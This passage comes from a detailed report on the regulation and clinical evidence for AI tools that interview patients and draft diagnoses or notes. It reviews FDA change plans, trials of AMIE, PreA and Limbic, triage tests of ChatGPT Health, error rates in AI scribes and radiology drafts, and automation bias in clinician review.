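Repeated benchmarks are therefore the best protection against a bad update, because the maker can run thousands of test cases before any patient is affected. Following up patients is better for finding mistakes that nobody thought to test for. The trade the FDA is considering makes sense for those mistakes and for later software changes. It makes much less sense for the basic question of how often Version A misses appendicitis, because patients would be at risk while the maker found out.

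There is also a dispute about who should do this work. A telehealth group, like the health care providers, wants manufacturers to be accountable, according to Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Hospitals have asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address the lack of money and infrastructure for monitoring, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. Their caution is understandable, because radiology has long used AI without an adequate way to monitor it, as a speaker told an FDA advisory committee. For Version A, only the maker can realistically do the work, because no hospital takes part in the encounter. For Version B, the maker needs help from the clinic, which knows the physician's final diagnosis.

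The EU's MDR already requires manufacturers to plan and carry out post-market surveillance, usually including follow-up studies of clinical performance. Manufacturers of Class IIb and III devices must also update their safety report at least once a year.

### Change plans, supplier updates and master files

The FDA accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes future changes and how it will test them, because a maker that had to file a new application for every update would either update rarely or skip required steps. The agency cleared one such plan with UpDoc. Covington notes that the first plans appeared in 2020, before Congress added them to the device statute. Crowell & Moring advises companies to start writing the plan during product design, since they submit it with the application.

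Version A's plan might allow a switch to a newer foundation model only if the new version passes the original benchmark, catches every case on a list of emergencies, and performs at least as well as the current one for older patients. The plan could not extend the tool to children or chest pain, because that would change its intended use. The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

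The plan works less well for changes that nobody could describe in advance. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls for these, from a record in the maker's own quality system to authorisation before release. The choice of control could reasonably depend on whether the change can affect the questions or the diagnosis. Even one new sentence in the model's instructions might need a lot of testing, while a new font would need little.

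Updates by the foundation model's supplier are the hardest case because the maker may not know about them. The FDA has asked about contracts and technical controls to detect these updates. Innolitics recommends that makers negotiate a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. In 2024 it also asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced update. A nightly test is cheap and worth having, but it can detect only changes that affect the cases it includes. A fixed version is safer, but only temporarily, since suppliers eventually retire old models.

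The FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file for foundation models. The supplier would confidentially give the agency information about a model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application, without necessarily seeing the contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

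Such a file would help a reviewer judge whether a benchmark had leaked into the training data, which Version A's maker cannot find out alone. But the FDA admits that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Medical devices are probably a small part of their business. Innolitics hopes suppliers will compete for device makers' business by being more open. A few may do so, but a voluntary system will be least informative about the companies with the most to hide.

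### Limbic's evidence for a conversational device

Limbic, the AI phone therapy company in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, provides the most detailed public example of evidence for a conversational device. Companies in the pilot collect data to support a later 510(k) or De Novo request. According to Giese, Medicare patients with depression have been able to use Limbic's product, Unpacked, in 20-minute sessions since late August 2026. Licensed clinicians supervise the sessions and receive safety alerts. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or dementia, among others.

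Limbic surrounds a foundation model with software it calls a cognitive layer. This software screens each message for risk, passes patients at risk to a human and gives the model narrow instructions for its reply. It checks the reply before the patient hears it.

The company and its co-authors published their study in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. It has all three kinds of evidence in the FDA's paper, starting with benchmarks of the separate parts. The part that detects suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others, for example, had an F1 score of 0.69 on a dataset of 2,626 messages. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct:

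F1 = 2 × sensitivity × correct share / (sensitivity + correct share)

A detector that catches 90% of dangerous messages, with 56% of its alarms correct, has an F1 score of 0.69. A detector that catches only 56% of them, with 90% of its alarms correct, has the same score but misses 44% of dangerous messages instead of 10%. That difference is very important for a safety alarm, so a regulator should ask for the percentage of dangerous messages caught and the percentage of correct alarms separately.

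To confirm their results clinically, the researchers randomly assigned 227 volunteers with problems such as low mood or worry to one live session with a human therapist, a foundation model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's layer. A group of 22 clinicians then rated the transcripts on a standard scale for therapists, without knowing who or what had led each session. The model with the layer averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the model alone, and also outscored the human therapists. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions exceeded a level that only the top tenth of the human-led sessions reached.

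The ratings of session quality are strong, but they do not measure whether patients get better. Each volunteer had a single session, none reported being at risk of self-harm, and they were not the Medicare patients with depression who now use the product.

The researchers repeated the comparison with four foundation models: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The models varied in quality on their own, but their scores were much closer together inside the layer. Giese suggests that such a test could support a change plan, because the maker would already have evidence about what happens when it replaces the model. This is probably the most useful idea for Version A's maker. A fifth model might not behave like the first four, so the maker would still need to repeat its benchmarks after each switch.

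Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used its products in the UK and North America. Clinicians could not read that many, so a language model applied the rating scale. The researchers checked its scores against the clinicians' ratings from the trial and against another 128 transcripts that experts had scored. Version A's maker could use a similar evaluator to find interviews in which the tool never asked about vomiting. A transcript is enough to judge most of a therapy session's quality, but Version A's maker would also need medical follow-up to find out the state of the man's appendix.

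Giese infers from Limbic's selection that the FDA considers the evidence sufficient to put the product on the market. That may be right for a supervised pilot, but public records do not show what the agency reviewed. The other three participants he lists, SonderMind, Cadence and Dexcom, have published little about their study designs.

He expects makers of interactive devices to need prospective studies with hundreds of participants. Hundreds can be enough when every participant contributes a score, as in Limbic's trial. But sensitivity depends only on the participants who have the disease, and a trial of Version A with 227 users would include only about 11 people with appendicitis.

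## What trials of AI patient interviews have found

Several trials of AI interviews with real people have measured how often the software named the right illness, how long visits lasted or how prepared patients felt. None of the trials with results reported below measured whether patients' health improved, and all of them used models from 2025 or earlier.

### AMIE with actors and in a clinic

Google first tested its medical AI, AMIE, with trained actors playing patients, as medical schools do in examinations. In the study that *Nature* published in 2025, the actors chatted by text with AMIE and with primary care physicians, and AMIE did at least as well as the physicians at diagnosis. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) point out in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* that this comparison restricted the physicians to text, which is not how they usually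 work.

Their own study, in the Boston clinic, ran from April to November 2025 and had no control group. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then, because of delays, on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures here come from the March 2026 preprint, which appeared seven months before Schaekermann announced the publication in The Lancet.

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis, or something very close to it, came first on AMIE's list for 55 of the 98 patients. It was among the first three for 73 and somewhere on the list for 88 (90%). With so few patients, the true share for the whole list could be anywhere from about 82% to 94%. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it was a clinician's best judgement.

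This is a good result for software that could not examine patients or read their records. But AMIE's first choice was wrong for 43 of the 98 patients, and Version A of the abdominal pain tool names only one likely diagnosis. A ranked list is much safer, and it is more useful to a physician than to a patient.

Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had a large advantage because they could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript.

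No supervising physician had to stop any of the 100 chats, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors stepped in with remarks three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News, however, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

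The choice of patients limits these safety results more than the small numbers do. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the man whose pain has moved to the lower right might never have reached AMIE. AMIE sent nobody to hospital, and the study therefore could not test whether it recognises emergencies, which is Version A's most important task.

The clinicians' experience is more relevant to Version B. They returned 60 surveys, and in 16 they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In 75% of the other 44, they found the transcript or summary helpful, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Nobody measured whether those changes were improvements.

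### A randomised trial of visit preparation

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent trial, which is also from Google. The trial ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. Of the 5,960 US adults randomly assigned, only 802 went on to have a health conversation that counted.

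Both groups talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the control group, the model had minimal instructions. In the other group, it followed a fixed sequence: ask about the visit and the symptoms, explain what to expect, answer general questions, suggest questions for the clinician and write a summary.

| Outcome | Minimal instructions | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated every step of the preparation as comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
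| Patients felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

Clinicians gave both groups' conversations similarly high ratings for medical safety. Both groups used the same model, so the differences between them must come from the instructions. A small company can therefore improve an interview without waiting for a better model. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results do not show whether using one is better than preparing alone.

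In the trial, patients stopped before the end of the preparation in 42% of conversations. This is a realistic figure for unfinished interviews, which Version A's maker would have to count in its own study.

Clinicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated. The Boston study found a similar mismatch, with physicians rating AMIE's empathy higher than patients did. A maker therefore cannot use patient satisfaction in place of medical review, or vice versa.

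Much larger trials are feasible. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment with 179 physicians and more than 17,000 completed visits. For some physicians, the researchers gave only some patients access to a medical chatbot. They also included physicians with no chatbot users among their patients, so they could detect whether seeing chatbot users changes how a physician treats other patients. The outcomes include prescriptions and later visits, which measure care more directly than a preparedness rating does.

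### PreA and the specialist's time

PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients and writes a referral report for a specialist, including possible diagnoses and suggested tests. It is the closest of these tools to Version B. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of PreA at two hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients or carers. PreA ran on a small OpenAI model, named in the paper as GPT-4.0 mini. One group used PreA alone, another used it with help from staff, and a control group did not use it.

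| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialists' rating of the report's value for care (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of how easy communication was (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Patients with staff support did about as well as those who used PreA alone, so the chatbot apparently needs no helper.

The 29% cut in consultation time is the strongest result, because the researchers measured it rather than relying on opinions. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report and 4 seconds on each control report. Including reading time, PreA saved them a little over a minute per patient, or about 24%. Patients spent about three and a half minutes on the interview, so the total time went up, but they could do it while waiting.

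The specialists' ratings are much less impressive than they look, because the control report contained only the patient's age and sex. Almost any medical history would be more useful than that. A fairer comparison would be with a form that patients fill in themselves.

The trial provides little evidence of whether PreA was right, because the specialists had read its report before they wrote the notes it was compared with. PreA's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's notes in 67% of the cases that the researchers compared. The two disagreed in 3% to 6% of cases, depending on whether history, diagnosis or tests were compared, and in the remaining cases the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. Agreement could mean that PreA was correct or that it had influenced the specialist.

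Tao and colleagues looked for such influence by testing whether a computer could tell the notes of PreA patients from those of the control group. It did little better than chance, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. The result is weaker evidence about rare errors, since a few specialists could accept a wrong diagnosis without changing the notes as a whole.

The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* notes that the trial tested more than history-taking, because the reports also suggested diagnoses and tests. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions and 56 valued its history-taking. Version C would offer only the history, so its benefit might be smaller.

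Before the trial, the researchers trained another version of PreA on recordings of real primary care consultations. With simulated patients, it performed much worse than the version used in the trial and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases. It had learned the shortcuts that hurried doctors take. A tool that another maker trains on old consultations could have the same problem.

### Why chatbots did better alone than with users

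In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied people deciding for themselves what to do about a medical problem, with no clinician involved. Each of 1,298 members of the British public read a medical scenario, named conditions that might explain it, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

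The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how often a relevant condition came up at each point.

| Model | Model alone with the full scenario | Model's side or user's side of the conversation | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Below 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Below 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Below 34.5% |

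Part of the loss happened because users did not give the models all the important facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

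The larger loss came afterwards, when users often left out relevant conditions they had seen. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their answers, 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

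The gap was smaller for choosing the right course of action, which matters more for safety. The models alone chose correctly in 56% of cases on average, and their users did so in at most 44%, about the same as the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Version A might not fail in the same way. The participants were not ill, all three models are now old, and the researchers used them as general chatbots, which mostly left users to decide what to mention. Version A would ask whether the pain had moved, and its report would give one clear recommendation. Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that a structured interview helps. But better medical knowledge alone would not have improved these results much, because the models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the facts.

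Cotte and colleagues studied what symptom checker users intended to do and what care they actually got. According to Cheng's (2026) summary on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, the AI assessment reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. Appropriate use of care is close to the right endpoint for Version A, but fewer visits are an improvement only if the people who stay at home are not seriously ill.

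### How well ChatGPT Health judges urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for consumers, in January 2026. Seven weeks later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which reports a test of the feature on 60 written cases. They varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. In each response, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

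ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent level of care than needed in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to the clear emergencies. Of the people who could have stayed at home, it referred 65% to a doctor.

The 52% figure, which attracted a lot of attention, depends on only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies among real users, because the cases were not chosen to represent them.

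ChatGPT Health recognised obvious emergencies but did badly when the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In an asthma case, for example, it identified an early sign of failing breathing but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Early appendicitis is also dangerous mainly because of how it can progress. In borderline cases, reassurance from family or friends made the advice more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care.

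OpenAI said in a news release that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). But Ramaswamy and colleagues quote the company describing a feature that can "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". That recommendation matters more than a diagnosis to someone deciding whether to go to hospital that night.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table covers the same two illnesses and uses one version of each written case.

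| How the case was worded | How the model had to answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own style | One letter only | 21% |

Every low rating of a free-text answer involved advice to seek care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis, the models typically told patients to check their glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. A physician who reviewed a sample of these answers considered them safe. Similar advice can therefore count as a failure or a success depending on the answer format.

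This is a convincing criticism of the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health performs well. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. All six models also had trouble with the asthma case when it contained only symptoms. Even with the original wording, only 4 of 12 responses sent that patient to the emergency department.

Conditional advice also works less well for abdominal pain. A person with diabetes may have a glucose meter, but the man with the moving pain can't test his appendix in the same way. Version A would have to ask more questions and then decide. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one that gives scripted answers to a model's follow-up questions, and it would suit Version A well.

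Later tests with written questions suggest that models still differ a lot. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk breathing problems too low, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Asking a model how sure it is does not help much in catching errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 missed emergencies, and the chatbots expressed high confidence in each of those answers.

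### How few studies are trials

Most research on medical language models involves no trial. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and 84 were randomised trials. The share with real patients is probably even smaller, because some randomised trials, such as Bean and colleagues', included no one who was ill.

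The trials also tend to test old models. Among randomised trials that named a model, the median gap between the model's release and the trial's publication was 21 months, compared with 3 months for preprints. Half of these trials did not specify the version precisely enough to identify the exact model tested.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the choice of model rather than to the slowness of trials. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. Researchers could reduce the delay by choosing the newest model when they register a trial, or by designing the trial so that they can replace the model.

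### Whether the evidence supports Version A or Version B

With simulated patients, researchers know the right answer and can include as many rare emergencies as they like, but simulations are a poor guide to how people behave. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models acting as patients, the models did better than the people had, and their results only weakly predicted where people would struggle. Real patients in Boston also trusted AMIE less than actors playing patients had.

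A simulation is therefore more useful for rejecting a tool than for approving it. If Version A misses appendicitis in an actor who answers every question clearly, it is unlikely to do better with a real patient in pain who writes only "stomach". Even if it catches every simulated case, the maker still has to find out what real patients leave out and whether they follow the advice.

| Study | Who used the software | Accuracy endpoints | Other endpoints | Closest version |
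|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Clinic patients, with a physician watching | Match with the final diagnosis | Safety stops, satisfaction | B |
| Tan and colleagues | App users preparing for a visit | None for diagnosis | Quality of preparation, confidence | C |
| Tao and colleagues | Hospital patients and carers | Agreement with specialists' notes | Consultation time, ratings | B |
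| Bean and colleagues | Healthy volunteers with written scenarios | Conditions named, action chosen | None | A |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Nobody; the researchers entered written cases | Urgency level | Crisis messages | A |

None of these studies would justify selling Version A. The two closest to it involved no patients, and both found problems with urgency, which matters most. In the Boston study, AMIE's patients read possible diagnoses before seeing a clinician, but they had an appointment within days and a physician on the call who could correct errors. If Version A's maker cited that study in an application, a reviewer could fairly object that it tested AMIE together with its supervisors.

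Version B has better support. AMIE shows that an interview can produce a list that usually includes the right diagnosis, and PreA shows that such a report can save a specialist time without obviously changing decisions. These results justify a larger trial in clinics, with physicians seeing every patient. Neither study compared the accuracy of physicians with and without a report, so the results do not show that physicians diagnose appendicitis more accurately with Version B's draft than without it.

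## Errors in generated reports and what clinician review catches

The case for Version B is that a physician reads each draft before anyone acts on it. How much this protects patients depends on how often the drafts contain serious errors and how many of those errors the physician notices. Most of the evidence comes from two related products: AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, and programs that draft radiology reports.

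### Kinds of error

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) looked for mistakes in 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 consultations, none with a real patient. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied a scribe in ordinary clinics at the University of California, Davis. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared five programs that write chest X-ray reports. The examples in the table come from Fox and colleagues, except the wrong diagnosis, which comes from Lim and colleagues.

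| Kind of error | Example | What a reviewer needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | The note of a telephone consultation describes a physical examination | Knowledge that nobody examined the patient |
| Omission | The clinician says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, but the note has no diagnosis | The transcript, or a memory of the visit |
| Misheard or misattributed history | The note records a grandmother's cancer as the mother's | The transcript, or a chance to ask again |
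| Wrong diagnosis | The report misses a large collapsed lung | The X-ray itself |
| False certainty | The answer about allergies is inaudible, but the note records an aspirin allergy | The recording, or a chance to ask again |

The harm from an error depends on the case. The patient with the invented aspirin allergy had chest pain, so the error could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The same error in a note about a rash would probably have mattered much less.

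Typed interviews prevent mishearing but not the other errors. If the man with abdominal pain writes "maybe it's moved a bit" and the draft reads "pain has migrated to the right lower quadrant", the software has turned a vague remark into a textbook sign of appendicitis. One error can also cause another. If the draft leaves out his vomiting, a physician who relies on it may think appendicitis less likely.

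### How often drafts contain errors

Taylor and colleagues asked 31 physicians to check some of their own drafts and rate how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. Fox and colleagues had an AI model flag possible errors, then told a panel of models to reject any they reasonably could. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

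In Ontario, a government purchasing agency gave two simulated recordings to every company bidding to supply AI scribes, and medical professionals read the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives their findings on the 20 products the agency approved. Lim and colleagues had three radiologists grade reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them.

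| Study | What it counted | Errors | How serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 clinic notes | Omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, misattributed or wrongly included statements in 9.3% | 5.3% of notes had an error that risked serious harm |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes | At least one confirmed error in 31.3% | 77% of graded errors could plausibly change care or affect safety |
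| Auditor General of Ontario | 20 scribe products | 9 invented content, 12 recorded the wrong drug, 17 missed mental health details | Not graded |
| Lim and colleagues | 1,434 ratings per program | Hallucinations in 0.3% to 17.4% | An unacceptable, clinically significant miss in 5.3% to 43.0% |

These rates are hard to compare. Lim and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination only if it could not have come from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image. Falsely reporting a collapsed lung would count as a diagnostic error instead. The Ontario figures describe products, so they do not show how often a typical note names the wrong drug.

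Fox and colleagues also measured how much their method affected the result. When they gave the reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it confirmed 79% of proposed errors, up from 9%. The share of sampled notes that contained an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Their scribes had no patient records to draw on, which probably led to some invented names and dates. Excluding those two kinds of error lowers the main figure from 31.3% to 24.8%.

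Software can look much safer when its errors are reported per sentence than per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. If errors were independent, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination. The researchers considered 44% of the hallucinations significant, so about 18% of such notes would contain a significant one. A hospital comparing Version B with a competitor therefore needs to know what each maker counted and who decided what was an error.

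Radiologists' reports contain errors too. In Lim and colleagues' study, readers found an unacceptable, clinically significant miss in 13.9% of their ratings of the hospital's own radiology reports. Of the five AI programs, only AIRead had a lower rate, at 5.3%, and at least one author is affiliated with its maker, Soombit.ai. The other four had higher rates than the radiologists.

Notes written by 18 clinicians scored higher than notes written by 11 AI scribes for each of five recorded visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The gap was widest for a visit about back pain, for which HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* gives average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the AI scribes. These scores measure overall quality, including organisation,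 and not just errors.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can test what reviewers miss by planting errors and counting how many remain after review. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes such an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors.

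*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to Fox and colleagues' study, notes that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions and false statements at about the same low rate, even though omissions ought to be harder to spot because nothing in the text points to them.

Diagnostic advice can also worsen a physician's own judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

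| Outcome | Correct advice | Advice wrong in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If these averages cover all six cases, the drop in the three with wrong advice was probably about twice as large. Also, only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem.

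An experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

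These results are good evidence that automation bias exists, but they are less useful for predicting how many errors a particular clinic would miss. Physicians may be more careful with real patients than in an experiment. But the three experiments put errors in 22% to 50% of the drafts or suggestions, and reviewers may be less alert when errors are much rarer.

### Drafts in clinical use

A large study of AI-drafted radiology reports in routine care is more encouraging. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system, who could start from an AI draft. It compared 11,980 model-assisted reports with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before using the model.

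Average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, though the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Other radiologists graded 800 of the reports without knowing which half had been written with a draft from the model. They found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 16 of the earlier reports and 17 of those written with the model.

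This is good evidence that the drafts did not cause a large drop in quality, but weak evidence about rare errors. If 1% of reports had a serious error, graders would see about 4 in each group of 400, and a rise to 8 could easily be chance. The corrections include only errors that someone noticed. The study was also not randomised, although a control group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no change in speed.

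AI drafts may help less experienced reviewers more. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports that junior radiologists who edited AI drafts averaged 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist then revised every report, so patients did not depend on the juniors alone to catch errors.

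*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists reviewed answers from Google's AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the answers. This figure excludes any hallucinations they missed. Cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall.

A radiologist checking a draft has the complete X-ray on the screen, and a physician using a scribe was present at the visit. The physician in Version B was not at the interview, so they can examine the man and question him again, but they cannot tell from memory whether the draft has changed what he wrote.

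### Guardrailed AMIE

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement much like Version B. The system, guardrailed AMIE, interviews a patient by text without giving a diagnosis or advice. A separate AI agent checks each message and rewrites any that contains advice. At the end of the interview, the system summarises the conversation and asks the patient to confirm the summary. It then drafts a clinical note and a message telling the patient what is probably wrong and what to do next.

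A primary care physician later reviews the transcript, draft note and draft message side by side. The physician can edit both drafts and either approve the message or arrange to speak to the patient. Unlike the physician in Version B, this reviewer does not examine the patient before deciding.

Actors played each of 60 cases three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same unusual rule as AMIE against giving advice, which probably made them perform worse than usual. After review, other physicians rated the overall quality favourably in 68.3% of AMIE's cases, 35.0% of the early-career physicians' cases, and 43.3% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases.

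The review itself was less impressive. Reviewers approved AMIE's message, sometimes with edits, in 93.3% of cases. Their edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases and worsened it in 13. AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so the reviewers had more room to make them worse than better. But the independent physicians considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases, and they mostly criticized how the reviewer had edited the notes.

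Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, although the consultation time came from an earlier study. AMIE asked about only 64.2% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, and a physician reading an otherwise sensible transcript may not notice that a question is missing.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Suppose 1 in 100 of Version B's drafts contains a serious error, and the physician catches and corrects 70% of these errors. Of 1,000 drafts, 10 contain a serious error and the physician corrects 7. The other 3 errors remain in signed reports. In general, if *e* is the share of drafts with a serious error and *c* is the share of those errors that the physician corrects, the share of signed reports with an error is

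*e* × (1 − *c*)

The table gives the number of signed reports per 1,000 that would still contain a serious error.

| Drafts with a serious error, per 1,000 | 90% caught | 70% caught | 50% caught | 30% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 53 | 5 | 16 | 27 | 37 |

The last row uses the rate of potentially serious errors in Taylor and colleagues' study, and the last column is close to the detection rate in Biro and colleagues' experiment. Together they give 37 faulty reports per 1,000, about 12 times the original estimate. Nobody has shown that either figure applies to an interview tool, but 70% is a fairly optimistic assumption unless the actual reviewers have been tested.

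Physicians may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. At one serious error per 100 drafts, a physician who reviews 20 drafts a day receives one about once a week. Most careful checks find nothing, so spending less time on them can seem reasonable. Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches, such as checking luggage scans for weapons, miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Participants in the British regulator's AI Airlock also expected clinicians who trust a scribe to check its drafts less carefully.

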